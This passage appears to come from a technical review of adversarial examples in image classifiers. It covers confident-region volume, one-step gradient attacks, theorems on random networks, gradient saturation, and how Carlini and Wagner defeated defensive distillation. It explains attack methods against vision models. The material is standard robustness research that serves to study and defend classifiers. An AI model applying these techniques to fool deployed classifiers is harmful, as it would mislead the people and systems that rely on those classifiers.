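A few studies have tried to measure volume more directly. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many of all possible images produce each value of the logit gap. It adapts a method physicists use to count how many arrangements of a system have a given energy.

The method moves randomly through the input space while keeping a running estimate of how common each logit value is. It favors moves towards rarer values until it visits all values about equally often. How strongly it had to favor each value then shows how rare that value is. Liu and colleagues used the network's gradient to propose changes to the input, because random changes to single pixels almost never lead to rare values.

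The method's estimate closely matched a full count in a test on 5-by-5 black-and-white images, of which there are only 33.5 million. The method was then applied to a small convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 28-by-28 greyscale images. A negative logit means "zero".

Most possible images had a logit of around −55, which gives a confidence that rounds to 100%. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12. This network therefore gives nearly every possible input the same label with high confidence.

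The method also found images with logits as high as 18, which the network confidently classifies as ones. These images are so rare that a version of the method that changed pixels at random stayed at logits between −55 and −53 for 60 million steps, which took about ten days. The version that used gradients covered the whole range of logits within two rounds. A confident region can therefore be easy to reach with gradients even if it takes up almost none of the input space.

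The exact ratios are unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that images with a logit of 18 are rarer than the most common kind by a factor of e^5,500, which is larger than the total number of possible images (256^784, or about e^4,347). The finding that most images have logits near −55 is more reliable, since the version with random changes also stayed there.

They inspected 200 images from each range of logits, and none with very negative or clearly positive logits looked like a digit. The same method had not converged for a larger residual network, and they caution that the results could differ for other networks. The experiment also had only two classes, so it doesn't show how the cube is divided among ten or a thousand.

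### What changes in more robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the public leaderboard RobustBench. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a set of strong attacks alters them within a small limit. The networks' robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%, and most of the more robust ones had been trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

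More robust networks had lower participation ratios, which fell from about 3,060 to about 250. Their confident regions were also farther from static, with squared distances rising from near zero to about 600. Salvatore and colleagues report completing the optimisation for all but two of the 180 combinations of a network and a class.

The samples looked like noise for nearly all networks. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, and only for the classes with the lowest participation ratios. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable horse, dog and deer came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140. ImageNet networks showed similar trends, and some of their samples contained recognisable textures and parts of objects.

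These differences are real, since the starting noise alone would have given a participation ratio near 3,063 for every CIFAR-10 network. But they don't establish that dimension is the cause. A search that travels farther replaces more of the starting noise with patterns from the network's gradients. Those patterns are likely to resemble one another, which lowers the participation ratio. Lower dimension and greater distance may therefore both be signs that a network needs larger changes before it becomes confident.

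The trend is also uneven. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, participation ratios still ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog region's measured dimension changed little over much of the rise in robust accuracy from 0% to 43%.

The 90% threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, while standard ones often give 95% or more, so 90% is a more extreme level of confidence for a robust network. Dividing a standard network's logits by 10, a form of temperature scaling, changes no labels and so leaves its robust accuracy the same. But it shrinks the network's 90% regions, so a search from static has to go farther to reach them.

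Other evidence suggests that robust networks can have larger confident regions in some places. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) searched for images that look like one class but that the network confidently classifies as another. They started with a photograph of, say, a goose and gradually changed it towards a photograph of a dog. At each step they removed the part of the change that would most affect the goose probability, and added a small correction to keep that probability high.

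The result looked almost exactly like the dog photograph, but a standard ResNet-50 confidently classified it as a goose. On average, the final images differed from their targets by about 2 levels on the 0–255 scale. Confidence stayed high along the straight line back to the original photograph, averaging 96%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues drew triangles to see how far the confident region extends between such lines. One corner of each triangle was the original photograph, and the other two were altered images that looked like other classes.

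| ImageNet network | Confidence in the original photograph | Average confidence over the triangle | Share of the triangle less than 10 points below the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 99% | 56% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 88% | 83% | 79% |
| DeiT-S, standard | 85% | 68% | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 76% | 59% | 43% |

Adversarial training increased the confident share for the ResNet-50 and reduced it for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The triangles are a tiny, carefully chosen part of the input space, so these figures don't estimate the volume of the confident regions. They do show that adversarial training doesn't necessarily shrink those regions in every direction.

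### Why two studies link dimension to robustness in opposite ways

Fort and colleagues (2022) found that networks with higher-dimensional confident regions were more robust, while Salvatore and colleagues (2026) found that they were less robust. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of dimension and robustness in different kinds of network.

The 2022 paper measures how large a region looks from a photograph, usually at a threshold of 50%. The 2026 paper measures how widely samples spread after a search from static, usually at 90%. Either quantity can change while the other stays the same.

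The 2022 paper also tested robustness to accidental damage. One test added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel value, and another used a standard collection of 15 kinds of corruption. Robust accuracy in the 2026 paper instead measures performance against changes chosen to fool a particular network.

If all the weights of the linear classifier have the same size, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically changes the logit gap by 0.05‖w‖, because most of its effects cancel out. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 8/255 in the most damaging direction shifts the gap by 1.74‖w‖. This shift is about 35 times as large, even though the attack moves the image a shorter distance than the noise does, so a network can easily withstand the noise and still fail against the attack.

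The networks differed too. For the corruption tests, Fort and colleagues trained wide residual networks of 11 different widths, using the same kind of data augmentation for all of them and no adversarial training. Wider networks had higher effective dimensions and were more accurate. Training on more images also raised the effective dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Among these networks, a high effective dimension may simply mean that the network has learned its task well.

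Even there, averaging the probabilities of several networks was an exception to the link between dimension and performance. It improved accuracy but lowered the effective dimension, and for small groups the drop was roughly proportional to the number of networks. This is probably because an image needs a high probability from several networks at once to get a high average. That fits the earlier finding that another network classifies many fooling images with less confidence.

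## From a correctly classified image to a confidently wrong one

A search that starts from random noise can reach a confident region of almost any class, but it doesn't measure how far that region is from a photograph. Attacks on correctly classified images measure that distance and the computation needed to cross it. For many ordinary networks, one gradient step turns a correct classification into a confident wrong one. The explanation doesn't require the network to be confident on most of its input space.

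### Small changes that add up

The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues starts from a linear classifier with gap g(x) = w·x + b. Suppose the gap is positive for the correct class and an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. The most damaging change subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel value then pushes the gap the same way, and the total shift is

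ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the weights have average size m, this equals εmD. Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the effects of thousands of pixels add up.

The earlier classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.1 has ‖w‖₁ = 307.2. Suppose it labels a photograph correctly with a gap of 10.

| Change to each pixel value | On the 0–255 scale | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | correct, 99.995% |
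| 0.033 | 8.3 | 0 | tie |
| 0.040 | 10.1 | −2.2 | wrong, 90% |
| 0.048 | 12.1 | −4.6 | wrong, 99% |
| 0.065 | 16.6 | −10 | wrong, 99.995% |

Going from the tie to 90% confidence in the wrong class takes a change only 22% larger than the one that reaches the tie. (The photograph needs some room for this, because a pixel value that is already 0 can't go down.)

The same classifier gives 90% confidence to only about 17% of random inputs. A photograph can therefore lie close to a confident mistake even when most of the cube is in the near-tie band. How close depends on how steep the gap is compared with its value at the photograph.

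Adding or subtracting ε at random typically shifts the gap by only ε‖w‖, about 55 times less than the chosen change does. To shift the gap by 10 this way, each pixel value would have to change by about 1.8, more than the difference between black and white.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but this holds only if the average weight stays the same size. If weights shrink in proportion to 1/√D, the shift grows only as √D. For the earlier classifier that averages 7-by-7 blocks, the shift doesn't grow at all, because there are 49 times as many weights and each is 49 times smaller. In all these cases, the advantage of a chosen change over a random one still grows with the number of dimensions. When the weights are equal in size, a chosen change produces a shift √D times as large as a random one does, which is 55 times for CIFAR-sized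 images and 388 times for 224-by-224 ones.

### One step on trained networks

In a deep network, the slope takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method computes how the training loss J changes with each pixel value, then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method takes one backward pass, about as much work as one training step on that image. For a linear two-class classifier, it finds the most damaging change exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

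They also recorded the networks' confidence in the wrong labels.

| Classifier | ε | Images misclassified | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

The maxout network's mistakes had an average confidence of 97.6%, so at least 76% of them had a confidence of 90% or more. One step therefore turned at least two thirds of the MNIST test images into mistakes with that much confidence. By the same reasoning, it did this to at least 57% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

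These changes were not tiny. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this size by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixel values. The method always moves the full distance ε, even if the predicted label changes earlier, so many of its images end up well past the point where two classes tie.

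More steps can produce confident mistakes on large photographs too. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that a ResNet-50 labels "Egyptian cat" with 28% confidence. After a change with a total length of 10 units, an average of about 7 levels on the 0–255 scale for a 224-by-224 image, the network labels it "traffic light" with 97% confidence. Limiting the change to 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 levels, still gave 96%. This shows only that such mistakes are possible, because it is one picture chosen as an illustration and the network was unsure about it from the start.

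An attacker can also change only a few pixels, but by a lot. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) looked for changes that give an image exactly the same logits, and so the same confidence, as some other image. A ReLU network with m classes is locally a linear map from pixels to m logits, so adjusting about m pixels is normally enough to move the logits in any direction. Their method moves the logits in many small stages, changing the same pixels each time. On MNIST, changing one set of 11 pixels in different ways took a network from high confidence in the original digit to high confidence in any other digit.

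The theory behind this method allows pixel values outside the valid range. In the worked example above, changing 11 pixel values while keeping them between 0 and 1 can shift the gap by at most 1.1, but flipping the label requires a shift of 10. So changing only a few pixels by enough to flip the label may not produce a valid image.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

A series of theorems since 2020 shows that a straight step works on most deep networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. This isn't obvious, because deep networks are not linear.

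*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that for almost all random weights, following the gradient flips the label after a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-sized input, this distance is about 1.8% of the input's length. The proof shows that the output at x is small and that the slope stays above a fixed minimum throughout a ball around x, so moving steadily downhill must bring the output past zero before the path leaves the ball.

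*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for a random two-layer network. With inputs scaled to length √D and weights scaled so that outputs are typically about 1, the slope is also about 1 and changes by only about 1/√D per unit of distance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a step of one unit in a CIFAR-sized space changes the slope by about 2%. The network is almost linear over such a short distance, so the step changes the output by nearly the slope times the step length.

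Their result covers smooth activation functions at any width that grows more slowly than exponentially with D. For ReLU, the hidden layer must also be somewhat wider than the input, which left a gap between these networks and the narrow ones Daniely and Schacham studied. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one step also works for two-layer networks with a broader range of activation functions.

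*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The theorem also implies that the step flips the output's sign without reducing its magnitude. If we read the output as a logit gap, the network is at least as confident in the new label as it was in the old one.

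That confidence is low at first, because a gap of about 1 corresponds to 73%. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 raises a gap of 1 to 10 without moving the tie surface, so the same change to the image then produces a mistake with at least 99.995% confidence.

The constants in these theorems get worse with every layer. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows fast enough with D. Such a network has essentially no adversarial examples, because it gives almost every input the same label.

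The most recent result, from Daniely and Mehalel (2026) in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, covers convolutional networks, which are more typical of image classifiers. They proved that one step flips the label of a large random network of this kind with probability at least 95%. The distance is again about ‖x‖/√D when most pixel values are not close to zero. They also showed that this is essentially the shortest possible distance, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that size. The proof assumes a fixed depth, a limit on how much wider each layer can be than the one before, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although they expect the result to hold there too.

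All these theorems are about untrained networks. Training makes the gap at photographs much larger, so a step of the same length would still flip the label only if the slope had grown in proportion. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham provides some direct evidence. They scaled each MNIST image to a length of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. That distance is larger than the theorem's scale of one unit in 28, but still a small fraction of the image's length.

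### Why large random noise usually fails

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound on how often random noise can flip a label. Suppose an image lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and we add a random change drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

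½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(D/2)

For a CIFAR-sized image, this probability is about one in 10 million when the random changes are ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, and about 3 in 10^28 when they are five times as long.

They then tested trained networks. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. On every image that a gradient attack could flip, they tried 2,000 random changes of each size. The last two columns below give the share of those images that at least one random change flipped. For the smaller datasets, all figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

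| Test images | Values per image | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by noise up to 5 times as long | Flipped by noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | 1.4% |

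The flat-boundary formula explains why noise is much less effective than a chosen change, but it greatly underestimates how often noise works on a real network. It gives noise ten times as long as the chosen change a one in 10 million chance of flipping the label on each try. At that rate, 2,000 tries should flip at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they flipped 40.6%. Either the attack often failed to find a much shorter change that crosses the boundary, or the boundary bends towards the image in many directions.

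Sutton and colleagues also constructed a simple case in which a classifier is accurate but fragile. Each of two classes is distributed uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the balls' centres are only 0.1 apart. The balls overlap heavily, but a flat boundary halfway between the centres still classifies at least 98.9% of points correctly. Nearly all the points are also within 0.1 of that boundary, so moving them 0.1 straight towards it can change their predicted class. A random change of length 1 does so for only about 2.5% of points, by a normal approximation.

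This contrast depends on a margin between the typical point and the boundary. If the two classes are the two halves of a ball, split by a flat face, random noise of a fixed length flips a share of the points that does not shrink to zero as the dimension D grows. This is because the typical distance to the face and the distance the noise moves a point towards it both shrink in proportion to 1/√D.

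Random noise is therefore a poor way to find mistakes near a correctly classified image, even confident ones. Training with noise is also a poor way to remove them. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of size 0.25 to the MNIST training images, the gradient sign method still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test images, with an average confidence above 97%. Sutton and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 with large random noise made attacks only slightly harder and greatly reduced accuracy.

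### What high-dimensional geometry guarantees

Some researchers have tried to prove that every classifier has adversarial examples, whatever its weights. Their theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that isn't too small.

Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to link error rate and distance in their experiment with two spheres. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

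Φ⁻¹(p) / √D

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in 10 million allows an average distance of at most about 0.23. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of around 10^−25.

The formula applies only if the classifier makes some errors, and high dimension doesn't guarantee that it will. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, on an unlimited supply of points from the same two spheres. This network learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples on either one.

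The bound also doesn't explain the errors found near real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but lies an average of 6.59 units from them. A convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were an average of 1.3 units away. Since the geometry allows errors about five times as far away, something about the trained network must make them closer.

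Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem for the cube that also covers classifiers without any errors. Suppose the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's images, compared with a density of 1 for uniform static. A random image of the class is then either already misclassified or within ε of a different label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

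This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. For uniform static, U is 1, so at least 99.3% of images are within 1 unit of an image with a different label. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but one unit is a smaller part of a larger cube.

For photographs, U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of several image classes by fitting a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which they vary. For 32-by-32 pictures of vegetable seeds, the average class took up about e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the cube, or 10^−1,067. U would then be at least 10^1,067, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 28 units, which is far enough to turn any image into plain grey.

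The volume estimate is rough because the boxes come from 300 original images per class and many altered copies. But an adversarial example within 3 units is guaranteed only if U is at most about 10^13, so even a huge error in the estimate would not make the guarantee hold.

The theorem also guarantees only that images lie near a point with a different label, which the classifier may not assign confidently. Shafahi and colleagues state that their classifier returns a label without a confidence level. They consider letting it answer "don't know" on part of the cube, and point out that an attacker could still push images into that part. The near-tie band is like this "don't know" region, because a small change that takes an image out of one class's confident region may leave it inside the band.

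A further theorem by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues can fill this gap for static, because it applies to sets of any size. They use it to show that reaching a chosen class takes little more distance than reaching any wrong class, if each class has at least a fixed share of the cube. We can apply the same inequality to a confident region instead of a whole class. If that region occupies a share V of the cube, at least 95% of the cube lies within

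1 + √(ln(1/V) / π)

of it. In the linear example, each class has a confident region that fills 8.5% of the cube, and the formula gives 1.9 units. For a region that fills only 10^−100 of the cube, it gives 9.6 units, less than half the typical distance between two random CIFAR-sized images. Like the narrow slab, such a region is fairly close to nearly all static despite its tiny volume. But photographs could all belong to the remaining 5%.

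Daniely and Schacham point out that concentration arguments depend on how the images are spread out and apply to every classifier, while gradient theorems like theirs depend on the network's weights and apply to any collection of images, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. People recognise photographs without being fooled by such changes, so a robust classifier for photographs presumably exists. That makes the gradient theorems more relevant to photographs, although they cover only networks with random weights.

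### What happens as images get larger

Testing the effect of dimension directly requires the same images at several sizes, so Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that if no classifier can resist changes of length ε on the original digits, then no classifier can resist changes of length 2ε on digits enlarged to twice the width, and vice versa. The enlarged images are also twice as long as vectors, so relative to their length, the best possible classifier is exactly as robust as before.

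With adversarial training, the change a network tolerated roughly doubled each time the image width doubled. Ordinary training didn't achieve this, and networks trained that way on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

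In a June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so the larger versions contained real detail instead of copied pixels. They used three collections: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten image generators. For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, which made 192 networks. They attacked each image with small gradient steps and stopped when the network first gave a wrong label.

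Their measure is the mean squared change per pixel value that is enough to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts this to levels on the 0–255 scale and to the total length of the change, using the most robust network for each collection and size.

| Pictures | Typical change per pixel value, width 64 | Width 400 | Total length of the change, width 64 | Width 400 |
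|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how we measure the change. The change per pixel value fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.8, which makes it harder to see. The total distance to a wrong label increased in all three collections, but by less than the length of the images as vectors, which grew by a factor of 6.25. An equally robust network would have tolerated a change 6.25 times as long, so by that standard the larger images were easier to attack.

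Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class had to move the image only moderately farther than untargeted attacks. At width 64, the average target class required about 1.9 times the distance, and the hardest up to 2.5 times. At width 400, the average was between 1.5 and 2.0 times. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that targeted attacks were practical for every combination of original and target class. These results support the claim that every class has inputs close to real images better than a search starting from static does.

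The attacks stopped at the first wrong label, so the study did not measure how much farther they would have to go to produce a confident mistake. If the gap kept falling at a steady rate, as in the linear example, the extra distance would be about 2.2 divided by the original gap, or somewhat more with 10 to 30 classes.

### Tilted boundaries, curvature and faint patterns

A common objection to the linear explanation is that it takes steep weights for granted. On this view, adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary tilts close to the images, which can happen in any number of dimensions.

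Suppose two classes differ along one direction, and the gap has a slope of 5 along it. A photograph with a gap of 10 is then 2 units from the boundary. Now suppose the gap also has a slope of 12 along a second direction, in which photographs don't vary, and the constant is adjusted so that their gaps stay the same. No photograph's label or confidence changes, but the total slope is now √(5² + 12²) = 13, so the photograph with a gap of 10 is 0.77 units from the boundary.

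This adds to the linear explanation more than it contradicts it. The sign attack works because the slope is steep compared with the gap, and tilt is one reason the slope can be steep without reducing accuracy. High dimension may contribute by providing more directions in which a boundary can tilt without causing errors on ordinary inputs. When Gilmer and colleagues trained their ellipsoid network on only a million points, at least 325 of its 500 axes had the wrong length. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points because the effects of the wrong axes largely cancelled out, but an attack could find errors.

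A second objection is that trained networks are not linear, so a single straight step may miss an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images altered by their own one-step attack, and its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and colleagues later broke such networks with attacks that take several steps. A network that resists a one-step attack but fails against a multi-step one can't be linear over the whole length of the single step.

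An attack can work even if the network isn't exactly linear. The proof by Daniely and Schacham only requires the slope to stay steep along the path, and an attacker who recalculates the gradient after each small step can follow a curved route. This assumes that the gradient hasn't rounded to zero, which can happen when the softmax saturates. Near-linearity also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work. Bartlett and colleagues cite a training method that keeps networks nearly linear around each image but makes them robust to single steps. Such a network can resist an attack if its slope is shallow compared with its gap.

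The third objection is that attacks exploit patterns, sometimes called non-robust features, that help to identify the class but are too faint for people to notice. The AI-generated pictures in the June 2026 study are a likely example, since traces of a particular image generator can be very faint. At width 400, fooling an undefended ResNet-50 on these pictures typically took a change of 0.06 levels per pixel value, compared with 0.33 for food. If spread evenly, a change of 0.06 would disappear when the picture was saved with whole-number pixel values.

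But a network can be fragile without having learned any pattern, because the gradient theorems hold for networks with random weights. Faint patterns may instead explain why training leaves the gap so steep in certain directions. A classifier that depends on a difference of half a level per pixel value must react strongly to changes of that size, and an attacker can make such changes on purpose.

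## When saturated confidence makes the search harder

A gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient, but high confidence in the correct label can make the gradient so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The attack then fails even if an adversarial example is as close to the input as before. A network that is confident almost everywhere can therefore be hard to search for adversarial examples, and several defences have looked strong only for this reason.

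### How the gradient fades

For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

−ln p_y = −z_y + ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit z_i is p_i − 1 for the correct class and p_i for every other class. The earlier picture got 87.6% for cat, 11.8% for dog and 0.6% for truck, so if it does show a cat, the gradient is −0.124 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. An attack that raises the loss therefore lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit more than the truck logit.

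With two classes, the slope of the loss in pixel space is the slope of the gap multiplied by 1 − p. At a gap of 20, 1 − p is about 2 × 10^−9, so the loss is nearly 500 million times flatter than the gap.

The sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't by itself stop it, but rounding can. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so once the gap reaches about 17, p rounds to 1 and p − 1 is exactly 0. Barron and colleagues put this threshold at 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. A gap of 5.5 corresponds to a two-class confidence of 99.6%.

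The other classes' entries stay nonzero at larger gaps, up to about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. Between 17 and 88, an attack still has a direction, but that direction is based only on raising the wrong classes' logits and leaves out the correct one. Beyond that, every entry is zero and the attack doesn't change the image.

### Aiming at a chosen class

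A search for a particular wrong class t can maximize ln p_t instead. The derivative of ln p_t is 1 − p_t with respect to the target's logit and −p_i with respect to every other logit i. If the correct class has nearly all the probability, these derivatives are about 1 for the target, −1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The search then approximately follows the gradient of the target's logit minus the correct class's logit, and the softmax does not shrink this gradient, however confident the network is.

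The table shows the factor that multiplies the slope of the gap when there are two classes.

| What the search changes | Correct class leads by 20 | Wrong class leads by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the log-probability of the correct class | 2 × 10^−9 | about 1 |
| Raises the log-probability of the wrong class | about 1 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| Raises the probability of the wrong class | 2 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 |
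| Changes the logit difference directly | 1 | 1 |

An untargeted search can therefore stall at the start, while a targeted search on the log-probability slows only after it succeeds. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for any number of classes.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST network and found that the logarithm matters. Objectives based on the probabilities themselves succeeded for only 44% to 55% of randomly chosen targets. Cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm of the probability, succeeded every time, with changes averaging 4.35 units in length. A logit difference also succeeded every time, with smaller changes averaging 3.47 units.

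Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target class's logit rises almost steadily, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one softmax-based objective, the average slope was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A search that balances this objective against the size of the change therefore can't use the same weight at both points. An objective based on the difference between logits avoids this problem because it doesn't use the softmax.

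### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, is the best-known defence whose apparent success came from saturation. It first trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, often 100. It then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

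During training, the second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division. When the division stops, the softmax receives these logits directly. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. In most cases, the distilled network's probabilities for the other nine classes rounded to 0.

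In early tests of defensive distillation on MNIST, the success rate of one attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also held against the fast gradient sign method.

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shrank the softmax inputs again and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack caused 96.4% of MNIST images to be classified as the attacker's chosen class, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Carlini and Wagner's later attacks, which optimized logit differences, succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

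Distillation barely changed the distance to adversarial examples on MNIST. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack could find. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average distance for a random target from 0.33 to 0.60 units. This benefit is larger than their verdict of "almost no value" suggests, but far smaller than the early results implied.

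Saturation does not explain every failed attack on these networks. Some of the attacks were targeted, so they should have kept a usable gradient. One likely reason they didn't is that a program can calculate p_t first and then take its logarithm, which loses the gradient if p_t has rounded to 0. Calculating ln p_t directly from the logits would have kept it. But the sign method still failed after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), however, reports that a simple targeted sign attack does get past distillation, and attributes its success to the targeting.

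An attack that uses logits can still fail if it uses the wrong ones. One older attack added up the changes in all the logits, so a very unlikely class moving from −100 to −90 counted as much as an equal change in the leading class. This attack also failed on distilled networks. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) avoids this problem by comparing only the target's logit with the highest of the others.

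### Choosing how confident the mistake should be

The objective that Carlini and Wagner settled on also lets a searcher decide how far past the tie to go:

max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ)

The search lowers this value until the target leads by κ. The objective is then flat, and the search only shrinks the change. If κ = 0, the target only has to tie, so the search typically ends inside the near-tie band. A successful search with κ = 9.1 on a ten-class network ends with at least 99.9% confidence in the target.

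Adversarial examples made with a larger κ are more likely to fool other networks too. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of the resulting images that also fooled the other network rose to nearly 100%. Fooling a distilled network as reliably took κ = 40. Logit leads of 20 and 40 both saturate the softmax, so its output can't be used to tell which images are strong enough to fool the distilled network.

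In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 classified it as a radio, then kept altering it. Three versions had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, and all three had a confidence of 1. The highest logit for any real photograph in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

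Raising two wrong classes together, the trick mentioned earlier, causes the opposite error. Confidence stayed near 60% throughout, while a growing share of the images fooled a second network. (Neither experiment limited the size of the change, so they don't show how strong an attack can be while it stays close to the photograph.)

Very large logits can also expose an attack. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, flagged images whose top logit was far above the usual range for that class. With a cautious threshold, the test flagged no genuine images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But an attacker can avoid detection by choosing a smaller κ.

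### Logit scale in robustness tests

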